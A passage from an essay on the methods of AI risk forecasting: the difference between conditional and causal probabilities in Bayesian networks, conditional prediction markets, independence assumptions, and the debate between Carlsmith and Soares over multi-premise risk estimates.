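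*Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Labeled Arguments*, by Wieten, Bex and colleagues, therefore uses a third label, "other", for correlations, definitions and similar links. In one example, a tumour's location in the lower oesophagus is correlated with a certain type of cell, which is often a result of acid reflux. If location and reflux both had arrows to cell type, learning the location alone would not affect the credence in reflux. The procedure avoids this by drawing an arrow from location to reflux.

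That arrow is useful for diagnosis, but reading it as causal would imply that moving the tumour could give the patient reflux. The finished network has no labels to prevent this misreading, so anyone using such a network for policy has to carry them over from the original argument. Evidence can then change beliefs along any arrow in either direction, but an intervention can have effects only forwards along causal and definitional arrows. Where possible, it is better to replace a correlation with its common cause, because the graph can then predict the effects of changing that cause.

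Definitions are easy to include unless something has both causes and parts. A company's budget and the skill of its staff might determine how thorough its safety testing is, while the coverage and variety of the tests define "thorough". Neil and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to ask for a probability given causes and parts together. Their reconciliation pattern keeps two models and adds a node that is true when both give the same answer. The analyst then sets this node to true.

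This works for evidence but can go wrong for interventions. Suppose that in the first model, testing is thorough exactly when the budget is large and the staff are skilled, and half of all companies have skilled staff whatever their budget. The second model, based on parts, gives thorough testing a probability of 0.3. With a small budget, the probability that the staff are skilled stays at 0.5. With a large budget, thoroughness in the first model depends only on skill, so requiring the two models to agree lowers the probability of skilled staff to 0.3. The graph would wrongly predict that giving a company more money makes its staff less likely to be skilled. A safer design gives the parts their own causal arrows from budget and skill, and calculates thoroughness from the parts.

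Analogies fit the induction pattern, which Neil and colleagues describe as entirely non-causal. For example, a client may want a testing firm with a good record on ordinary commercial software to test a system whose failures could kill people. The pattern has nodes for the firm's record, the new job's similarity to past jobs, and the firm's competence at the new job. A graph of AI risk could treat the history of nuclear regulation in the same way when estimating how governments will respond to AI accidents. Like MTAIR's module on analogies, it would separate whether the history is true from whether it is relevant.

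If the cases in an analogy are too different, Neil and colleagues suggest giving every outcome the same probability, to represent ignorance. For AI catastrophe, the result would depend on how the analyst divides the outcomes. With only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", rejecting every analogy would put the risk at 50%, but splitting "no catastrophe" into "minor harm" and "no harm" would reduce it to 33%. An analyst who rejects an analogy therefore needs another source for the probability, such as the causal part of the graph.

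## Whether conditional forecasts show what an action would do

Forecasters can estimate P(catastrophe | policy), the probability of an AI catastrophe if governments adopt a certain policy. They can also estimate the probability for a world without the policy. Choosing the option with the lower estimate can be a mistake even if both estimates are accurate.

### A treaty that comes with bad news

Suppose that alignment has a 50% chance of being hard. If it is hard, early AI systems cause accidents that alarm governments, and the chance of an international treaty restricting AI development is 60%. If it isn't hard, the chance of a treaty is 10%. The treaty helps in either case: it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 40% to 30% if alignment is hard, and from 2% to 1% if it isn't. Two thousand possible futures would then divide up like this:

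| Alignment | Treaty | Futures | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Hard | No | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Not hard | Yes | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Not hard | No | 900 | 2% | 18 |

Catastrophe happens in 181 of the 700 futures with a treaty (26%) and in 178 of the 1,300 without one (14%). Someone who learned only that governments had signed the treaty should therefore raise their credence in catastrophe from 18% to 26%.

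If governments signed in all 2,000 futures, there would be 300 catastrophes in the half where alignment is hard and 10 in the other half, or 15.5% overall. If they never signed, there would be 400 and 20, or 21%. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points, although comparing the conditional probabilities would suggest that it raises the risk by 12 percentage points.

The difficulty of alignment affects both whether there is a treaty and whether there is a catastrophe. Alignment is hard in 86% of the futures with a treaty and in only 31% of those without one, so comparing the two groups mostly compares futures where alignment is hard with futures where it is easy. The second calculation removes this difference by deleting the table that makes the treaty depend on the difficulty, as the truncated factorisation requires.

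Even a weak link between how hard alignment is and whether there is a treaty can hide the treaty's benefit. If the chance of a treaty were 19% when alignment is hard and 10% when it isn't, both conditional probabilities would be exactly 20%, and the treaty would seem to make no difference.

A belief graph with a single arrow from treaty to catastrophe could contain the 26% and the 14% without error. But anyone who used the graph to choose a policy, as the MTAIR team hoped to do with its model, would oppose a treaty that works.

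### Forecasts from conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected conditional forecasts for *Conditional Trees* (2024). They held hour-long interviews with three "superforecasters" (generalists with an excellent forecasting record) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events along the way that would change the estimate. The result is a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network in which each event multiplies the risk by some factor.

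The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and narrowed them to 13. Eight superforecasters answered all or nearly all of these, and 11 experts worried about AI each answered a random selection. Both groups estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely extinction would be if that event happened.

The event dated to 2030 that both groups found most informative was a warning in which AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year or stopping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the experts gave this warning a 37% chance and extinction a 17% chance. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces the experts' diagram, in which the risk of extinction is 31.6% if the warning happens and 14.3% if it doesn't.

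The risks of 31.6% with the warning and 14.3% without it, weighted by their 37% and 63% chances, average to about 21%, not 17%. The gap comes from how McCaslin and colleagues calculated the figures in their diagram. Only five experts had answered this question, so the team divided each one's estimate of the risk given the warning by their estimate of the overall risk. They then multiplied the average of these ratios, about 1.9, by the whole expert group's average estimate of 17%. They calculated the figure for no warning in the same way.

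Averages of ratios can be inconsistent even when each expert's forecasts are consistent. Suppose one expert gives the warning a 10% chance and puts the risk of extinction at 30% with it and 7.8% without it, for an overall risk of 10%. Another gives the warning a 60% chance and puts the risk at 20% either way. The average chance of a warning is 35%, the average overall risk is 15%, and the average ratio of conditional risk to overall risk is 2 with the warning and 0.89 without it. Multiplying the average overall risk by these ratios gives risks of 30% and 13.3%, whose weighted average is about 19% instead of 15%. This happens because the expert who thinks the warning less likely also expects it to matter more. At least one person in the real survey fit this pattern, giving the warning a 5% chance and saying it would triple the risk.

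So the 1.9 is a rough guide to how much five people would change their minds, and nobody actually held a credence of 31.6%. The superforecasters' average ratio of 13 was even less representative. It was that high mainly because one of them would have raised the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. Three of the others would not have changed their estimates.

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find informative questions, and conditioning is the right tool for that. On average, the superforecasters found the questions for 2030 nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The researchers note that the links in a conditional tree can be causal but don't have to be, and that they didn't ask the experts which ones were.

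When asked to suppose that no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, the superforecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of extinction by a fifth on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind. A government would be making a serious mistake if it sabotaged alignment research because of this forecast, since that could prevent aligned AGI without preventing unaligned AGI.

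### How a warning can be bad news and still help

When FRI published a summary of the study, a reader asked why the experts were so sure that a warning would raise the risk, since it could also prompt politicians and AI companies to act.

Like the visible damage in Carlsmith's argument, a warning can be both a sign of danger and a cause of greater safety. The treaty in the earlier example could instead be a warning that is more likely when alignment is hard and that prompts governments to act. With the same numbers, learning of the warning raises the estimated risk to 26%, even though the warning makes every possible world safer. A harmless public demonstration of the same danger might bring this benefit without the accident. If researchers had planned to hold it anyway, it would not be additional evidence that alignment is hard.

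The warning event the experts considered could also do harm directly, since AI systems that control bank accounts and elections already have some power over people. The ratio of 1.9 combines this harm with the bad news and any good the response would do. The Forecasting Research Institute replied to the reader that the sample was very small and that experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful reaction.

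The wording of the question may have contributed. The expert who suggested the event had described an insufficient response, such as a crude workaround or "security theater", but the final question left this out, so respondents had to guess how people would respond. Another question did specify an insufficient response. In it, AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people, and a panel of experts then judges that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The superforecasters' average ratio for this question was 23, although one strong opinion again had a large influence on the average.

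FRI's reply also mentioned an earlier project in which a warning had the opposite effect. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Participants gave forecasts of about ten minutes each on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four. These are the median answers of the concerned group, whose starting estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%:

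| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Countries enforce an international pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% |
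| AI kills increasing numbers of people in two separate events (ten-minute forecast) | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| The same kind of event (hour-long forecast) | 5% | 17% | 23% |

The last two rows disagree on whether the deaths would be good or bad news. The wording may have differed slightly between the two versions, as it did for another question in the project. The participants may also have thought harder about how society would respond when they had more time, and FRI's reply attributes the lower figure mostly to society's response. Either way, a panel's answer can change direction from one forecast to the next, which is a separate problem from whether it represents a causal effect.

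In the first row, the researchers' opinions are evidence of how large the risk is. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if respected researchers became less worried, but bribing those researchers to announce lower numbers would not reduce the risk. The row about a pause is harder to interpret. A pause might reduce the risk by giving safety research more time, but a world whose governments can agree on a pause and enforce it is probably better at handling AI in other ways too. The difference between 9% and 22% could therefore exaggerate the effect of a pause, just as the comparison in the treaty example hides the effect of the treaty.

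The 21% in both columns for mandatory testing doesn't show that testing is useless. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a regulation might reduce risk and also be a sign that AI had become more alarming, and these two effects on the forecast could cancel out.

### Whether people answer the question they are asked

The discussion so far assumes that forecasters answer conditional questions as conditional. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read their question in two ways, either isolating the effect of an event on the risk or considering everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030. Based on participants' written reasons, they believe most did the latter. For example, one participant said that their estimate of the risk would fall to about 25% if humanity survived a year of economic growth above 15%, because such growth would mean AGI had arrived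 and hadn't killed everyone that year.

Psychological experiments give some reason for doubt. In *Causal Schemas in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (1980), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are equal. Many people said they were equal, but among the rest, far more thought the first was higher, where the inference runs from cause to effect.

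Another of their problems, more like the treaty example, concerns Peter, who may install a burglar alarm before the end of next year and whose home may be burgled in the same period. Most people said that he is more likely to install an alarm if his home is burgled than if it isn't. Most also said that a burglary is less likely if he installs an alarm than if he doesn't. These answers contradict each other, because if an alarm is more likely given a burglary, a burglary must also be more likely given an alarm. People seem to have answered the first question by thinking of a burglary prompting Peter to buy an alarm, and the second by thinking of the alarm keeping burglars away.

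Some forecasters who are asked for the chance of catastrophe given a treaty might likewise think only of what the treaty does. Suppose everyone on a panel accepts all the numbers in the treaty example, but half of them answer the conditional question and half the causal one. Their average would be about 21% with a treaty and 17% without. The panel would appear to believe that the treaty makes catastrophe more likely, although every member knows that it reduces the risk, and the averages would be wrong for both questions.

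The experiments used short puzzles and participants with no special training, so experienced forecasters with an hour to think may do better. But McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent answers, and that there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Some forecasters gave a higher probability to an event and extinction happening together than to extinction alone, which can't be right. The survey software could catch that mistake, but it couldn't detect when someone had answered a causal question instead of the conditional one.

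### Markets that pay out only if a policy goes ahead

Conditional prediction markets put the question to traders who have money at stake. Imagine a contract that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe and nothing if there isn't, with a full refund if governments don't sign the treaty. A buyer who pays a price of p gains 1 − p if there is a treaty and a catastrophe, and loses p if there is a treaty and no catastrophe. The buyer breaks even on average when:

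p = P(catastrophe and treaty) / P(treaty) = P(catastrophe | treaty)

In the treaty example, this contract would cost about 26 cents, and a matching contract conditional on there being no treaty would cost 14 cents. Nobody could collect a payout after human extinction, so a real market would need to use a less severe outcome.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to make decisions, which he calls "futarchy" when governments do it. His slides for *Conditional Markets* compare the probability of war if the United States moves troops with the probability if it doesn't, and list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. *Decision Selection Bias*, a later post on Hanson's blog, compares a company's share price if the board dismisses the chief executive with the price if it doesn't. If boards mostly dismiss chief executives after learning bad news that traders haven't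 heard, the share price conditional on a dismissal will be low even when the dismissal would help.

Critics consider this problem more serious than Hanson does. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, describes a hypothetical election in which the choice of president has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack. An outside event affects both the vote and the danger, so the probability of an attack is 1/3 if one candidate wins and 1/4 if the other does. Traders have an incentive to settle on those numbers, and voters who relied on them would wrongly conclude that their choice affects the risk. Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies unless their organizers take care.

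Dynomight later invented a cleaner test, which Hanson describes in his reply. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Each coin has its own market, which pays $1 for heads. A day before trading ends, someone reveals which way coin B always lands. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the other market.

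If coin B turns out to be the heads coin, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and everyone will get a refund. Before the truth comes out, the contract is therefore worth almost $1 to a trader, although flipping coin B would produce heads only 59% of the time. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders bid far more for coin B than for coin A.

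In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts this result. He attributes it to new information arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides. In the experiment, the prices were no longer misleading once the truth was revealed. He therefore recommends announcing the time of a decision just before making it, so that traders don't have to allow for information that might arrive in between. He would also allow trading by people who know what the decision-makers know.

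A second version of the coin problem shows why the timing matters. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Suppose coin B has the higher price until one of these happens. Half the time the market closes first, and the organiser flips coin B without knowing whether it is the heads coin. The other half, the truth comes out first, and the organiser eventually flips coin B only if it is the heads coin. The organiser flips coin B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and flips it and gets heads with probability 0.59, so the fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. Coin A is worth only 60 cents, so an organiser who trusts the prices on an ordinary day will choose the worse coin. Hanson's solution is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

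*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that conditional forecasts can be biased even when the market makes the decision itself. Hanson could offer that arrangement as an answer to earlier examples because they relied on hidden facts from outside the market, such as a trick coin. But the market's decision depends on what all the traders know together. If it approves a proposal only when other traders have good news, someone buying a contract that counts only after approval should bid as if that news had already arrived. The post argues that the resulting bias is worst when individual estimates are noisy and widely spread, which is also when combining many people's estimates should be most useful.

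Both sides accept that a conditional price can differ from a causal effect, but they disagree about how easily the people running a market can prevent this. Hanson's remedies seem reasonable for a company that has set a date for its decision, but they are much less suited to forecasts about AI in 2030 or 2050. Governments will learn a great deal, some of it secret, before they decide on a treaty, and most of the forecasts they might consult will be years old by then.

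### Closing the gap

Forecasting just before the vote would help show the treaty's effect if the difficulty of alignment had become public by then. A market would put the risk at 30% with a treaty and 40% without if alignment was hard, or at 1% and 2% if it wasn't, so its prices would favour the treaty in either case. Everyone would already know how hard alignment was, so the decision would reveal nothing more about it.

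Forecasters can do much the same in advance if they know the common cause. They can estimate the risk with and without a treaty separately for hard and easy alignment, then weight both cases equally, since each has a probability of 50%. This gives the correct risks of 15.5% with a treaty and 21% without one. But this method fails if they overlook another common cause, such as how well governments cooperate.

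Deciding at random removes the influence of every common cause, including unknown ones. If governments tossed a coin to decide on the treaty, alignment would be equally likely to be hard with and without it, and the conditional probabilities would be 15.5% and 21% respectively. No government would settle an AI treaty this way, so people have looked for more practical versions. Hanson has suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a market would otherwise approve, because cancelling a planned change usually costs less than making an unplanned one.

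The contract must then be written to count only if the rejection was random. In the treaty example, the rule would block 5% of the treaties that governments wanted to sign. The ordinary price for "no treaty" would barely move, from 13.7 to 14.2 cents, because in most cases without a treaty, governments would not have wanted one. A contract that counted only after a random rejection would be priced at about 35 cents, compared with 26 cents for one that counted only if the treaty went ahead. That comparison is fair, and it shows that the treaty lowers the risk when governments want it.

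Traders also have little financial reason to study a question that chance will rarely settle. If only one decision in a thousand is made at random, a contract that counts only in that case will nearly always be refunded. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests running markets on a thousand questions and announcing that only one, picked at random, will count and the rest will be void. Traders could then use the same money in all of them. This might work for a city with many small policies to test, but there may be only one chance to negotiate an AI treaty.

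The remaining option is to ask about the intervention directly. FRI's plan for forecasting projects includes a separate stage of "risk mitigation forecasts", in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce risk the most. In a careful question about the treaty, respondents might suppose that governments sign it next month for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, with everything before then unchanged. Also asking how likely a treaty is if alignment is hard, and how likely if it is easy, would help to show whether a respondent had confused this question with the conditional one. A respondent who thinks that treaties mostly follow alarming discoveries should usually estimate a higher risk on learning of a treaty than on imagining one imposed from outside.

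Answers about interventions are harder to check, however. If accidents frighten governments into signing the treaty, what happens next is some evidence about the conditional forecast of 26%, but little evidence about the 15.5% forecast for the intervention, because the signing was not independent of the danger. Forecasters can build a track record on conditional questions whenever the conditions come true, but for interventions they need cases in which chance, or something else unconnected with the outcome, determined what people did.

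## What a missing arrow assumes about independence

Leaving an arrow out of a risk graph is a claim, just as including one is, and the content of that claim depends on the kind of graph. People who draw these graphs usually explain the arrows they include but say little about the ones they leave out.

In a belief graph, a missing arrow between two claims means that once a person knows whether the later claim's parents are true, the earlier claim gives them no further information about the later one. In a causal graph, a missing arrow is a claim about the world that neither variable directly influences the other and that no cause missing from the graph influences both. If this holds throughout the graph, then once someone knows a variable's direct causes, only its effects give further information about it. Philosophers call this the causal Markov condition.

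Suppose a graph has one node for "company A loses control of its AI system" and another for "company B loses control of its AI system". If nothing else in the graph connects them, leaving out an arrow between them assumes that neither event affects the other and that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The second assumption can be false even when the first is true. If both companies use the same training method, a flaw in it could make both systems fail, so news of a failure at A should make an analyst more worried about B. Adding an arrow from A to B would correct the probabilities, but in a causal graph it would also imply that fixing A's system makes B's safer. The analyst should instead add the shared method as a common cause.

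A belief graph can also correctly omit an arrow that a causal graph needs. In one version of the treaty example, learning whether there was a treaty left the risk of catastrophe at exactly 20%. A belief graph containing only the treaty and the catastrophe therefore needs no arrow between them, but a causal graph does because the treaty lowers the risk.

### Six premises at 60%

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that simpler models of cyber risk often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. This assumption can cause large errors when a catastrophe requires many things to be true at once.

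Suppose an argument requires six premises, and someone has 60% credence in each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

Now suppose that a hidden factor affects all six and is equally likely to be high or low. Each premise has a probability of 90% if the factor is high and 30% if it is low. The credence in each premise is still 60%, but the probability that all six are true is now:

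(0.5 × 0.9⁶) + (0.5 × 0.3⁶) = 0.266

That is almost six times as high. The separate credences put only loose limits on the joint probability. Six premises at 60% each could all be true with any probability from 0 to 60%, depending on how they are related.

Going through the premises one at a time shows where the difference comes from. Each premise that turns out to be true is evidence that the factor is high, which makes the next premise more likely:

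| Premises known to be true | Credence that the factor is high | Credence in the next premise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One | 75% | 75% |
| Two | 90% | 84% |
| Three | 96% | 88% |
| Four | 99% | 89% |
| Five | 99.6% | 90% |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 27%. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because each credence is conditional on all the earlier premises. A graph of such a list has all 15 possible arrows, one from each premise to every later one. Carlsmith's list has this form, so it doesn't assume that his premises are independent. But his answer still depends on how well he conditioned each credence on the earlier premises. Someone who gave the sixth premise in this example 60% without imagining a world where the first five were true would have unknowingly assumed independence.

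### Doubt about a theory or a real common cause

The hidden factor could be whether a theory is right. Someone might be undecided about a general theory that advanced AI systems pursue goals and resist control. Each premise is 90% likely if the theory is right and 30% likely if it is wrong. The factor could also be how intense competition between developers turns out to be. Intense competition could strengthen the incentives to build dangerous systems, leave less time for alignment research and make companies quicker to deploy.

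Every probability in the example is the same under both interpretations, but the effects of actions differ. If the factor is competition, a treaty that cut the chance of intense competition from 50% to 25% would cut the probability of catastrophe from 27% to 13%. If the factor is the truth of a theory, no treaty can change it. A good argument might lower someone's credence in the theory from 50% to 25%, and their credence in catastrophe to 13%, without making anyone safer.

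Learning that one premise is false lowers the credence in each of the others from 60% to 37.5%, because it suggests that the factor is low. If a government instead makes the premise false by passing a law that has no effect on the factor, the credence in the others stays at 60%. The difference matters if some other route to catastrophe doesn't need the premise that the law made false.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, criticised Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies. Carlsmith's candidates for a factor connecting his premises were a fast or concentrated jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society, and whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and a prominent pessimist about AI, "is right about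 stuff in general". He saw little connection in the world itself between how easy alignment is, when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds, so his best candidates for linking those variables were "more epistemically-flavored", like the one about Yudkowsky.

A causal graph of Carlsmith's argument could reasonably include incompetence as a common cause, because a reformer could try to reduce it, and doing so might improve several of the premises at once. The graph should leave out whether Yudkowsky is right, because people can only find that out, not change it. However, a belief graph that leaves it out might badly underestimate the total probability.

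It is easy to count a doubt about a whole picture too often. Carlsmith felt that his argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities. Because the doubt is about the whole picture, it should shrink as the premises come true. In the table above, the person's credence that the factor is low falls from 50% to 4% after three premises come true. Someone who instead lowers the probability of all six premises by the same amount counts the same doubt six times.

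### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to what he saw as a common way of getting probabilities that are too low. A forecaster lists the stages that must happen on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. Yudkowsky's example was from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, for a total of about 2%.

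By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate in August might have been reasonable, but objects to the estimates for the later stages. If Trump had already won the early contests, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance of passing each remaining stage should have been well above 50%.

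Yudkowsky thinks even people who know the rule find this kind of mistake hard to avoid, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. He gives two further reasons why the method produces low numbers. First, people overlook other routes to the outcome, which may bypass some of the stages. In Trump's case, the sixth stage was a fight at the party's convention, and Arbital points out that he won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. Second, people prefer moderate probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. The market price in March implied roughly 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, and a pundit who gave those figures would have sounded reckless.

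The Trump example explains the error well but is weak evidence of how often people make it. Yudkowsky chose it after a surprising result, and by March traders knew not only that Trump had passed four stages but also, for instance, who was left in the race. Some of the gap between 25% and 75% therefore reflects news that careful conditioning in August could not have supplied.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In a reply included with Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said his probabilities were already conditional, and he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than any other. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader reported that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament,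 used the method all the time.

A third reader defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival technology more likely. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust about 30 probabilities for them. The reader doubted that anyone could do this fully.

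### Carlsmith's defence and Soares's reply

Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage problem in his report and acknowledged that it may be hard to imagine updating on earlier premises. But he warned that reducing an argument to very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. Besides the shorter version with three premises, he wrote positive versions, which claim that things will go well. The positive versions gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which agrees with his original 5%, although he had deliberately tried to make the versions consistent.

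Soares still worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the method. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two. Soares's own quick estimates for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he tried the six premises, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to condition enough.

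Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one factor drives several premises, it should be a premise itself. For Trump's nomination, that premise might be "Trump is a really effective campaigner", with some probability left for his winning even if he isn't. In a graph, this means adding the missing common cause.

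Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to disempower humanity. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering a stronger connection between these two premises. Raising his credence in disempowerment from 40% to 70%, for example, would raise his overall estimate from 5% to 9%.

### Catastrophe by many routes

Soares's other objection was that Carlsmith had made the wrong outcome depend on a long list of premises. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. His positive versions keep this structure, so middling answers to six premises make catastrophe look about 2% likely and survival about 98% likely.

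Soares suggested also trying an argument in which risk is disjunctive, meaning that survival requires several things and the failure of any one is enough for catastrophe. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community that takes alignment seriously. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used the numbers to illustrate the form of the argument and did not endorse them.

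Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that survival surely doesn't require all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community. If survival is certain when all three are present and has a 30% chance otherwise, the overall chance is 46% instead of 22.5%.

The objection about independence also applies to the survival argument. A capable research community might make an alignment problem easier to solve, and extra time would help such a community form. If the three conditions tend to occur together, the chance of all three is higher than 22.5%, though it can't exceed 50%, the probability of the least likely one.

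When any one of many failures is enough to cause catastrophe, wrongly assuming that they are independent usually makes the risk look too high. Suppose there are ten routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a hidden factor puts all ten at 19% or all ten at 1%, with equal chance, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs is 49%. It is lower because the failures tend to occur together, and several at once still count as only one existential catastrophe. Leaving the same common cause out of a belief graph can therefore make the risk look too low if catastrophe requires all of the premises, or too high if it requires just one.

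### Combining answers from different people

Correlation can also appear when researchers combine several people's estimates. An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people often discuss the subject, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, and then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked a random respondent's answer for each premise and multiplied the answers together. One simulation might therefore combine an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about whether humans could contain a dangerous system.

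The risk of catastrophe was below 3% in about half of the simulations and above 50% in about 5% of them. The essay's best estimate was 1.6%, and it argued that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. A product of probabilities is very sensitive to small numbers, so one answer of 2% keeps the total at 2% or less, even if every other answer is 100%.

Critics objected to picking the answer to each premise separately. Suppose one respondent gives every premise 90% and another gives every premise 30%. Their totals are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average total is only 4.7%, as in the example with six independent premises, and 62 of the 64 possible mixtures match neither person's answers. Carlsmith had tried a rough simulation with high and low values for his premises and had noted that such sampling misses certain correlations.

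Multiplying each survey respondent's own answers gave an average total risk of about 17%, compared with a little under 10% for mixtures of different people's answers. The comparison is not exact because some respondents skipped questions, but it suggests that mixing answers removed nearly half of the average risk.

Most of the drop to 1.6% came instead from the essay's use of the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does. For the two respondents above, it gives 2.8% instead of 27%. Although there are arguments for pooling forecasts this way, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 53% and a 50% chance that it is 0.07% should bet as if it were 27%. The essay's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world doesn't make the overall probability of catastrophe low, because that probability also averages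 in the high-risk worlds.

### Correlation between people and within one person's credences

Whether an arrow can be left out of a belief graph depends on how much a person would change their mind about one premise on learning that another was true. The survey could not measure this. It could show whether people who gave one premise a high probability also gave high probabilities to the others, but either relationship can exist without the other.

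The two respondents above might each regard the premises as independent. After learning that the first five were true, the pessimist would stay at 90% on the sixth and the optimist at 30%. Neither respondent's graph would need arrows between the premises, even though their answers are perfectly correlated across the two of them. Conversely, a whole group might agree on 60% for every premise and also agree about the hidden factor. A survey would find no correlation because their answers wouldn't vary, but every member's graph would need the arrows or the factor.

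Disagreement between other people can make one person's credences correlated. Someone who thinks a pessimist and an optimist are equally likely to be right should treat which of them is right as a hidden factor common to all the premises. Each premise that turns out to be true then makes the pessimist more credible about the rest. Averaging the two opinions separately for each premise loses this correlation.

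The independence assumption also affects what would settle a disagreement. If the pessimist and the optimist both learn that the first premise is true, their totals rise to 59% and 0.24%, so they agree on that premise but are slightly further apart on the conclusion.

The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its project with people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved much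 towards the other during the project.

One explanation is that the groups disagree about something more general than any single question, such as how much to trust long arguments about unprecedented events. Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence of such differences in worldview. They also found that the groups had different expectations about the longer term, which no question due by 2030 could settle. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the result may not apply to people with more moderate views. The result is still a reason to add a node for the general disagreement to a graph that includes both camps, with arrows to the premises it affects. These arrows would be evidential, since changing how much people trust long arguments would not change what AI systems do.

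## Whether do-calculus applies to graphs drawn from arguments

People who turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks sometimes cite do-calculus as the way to test policies on them. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, for example, credits it with turning such networks into "laboratories for counterfactual exploration". But do-calculus starts from a causal graph and can't check whether a graph is causal. Its usefulness for a graph drawn from an argument therefore depends on where the arrows came from.

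### The three rules

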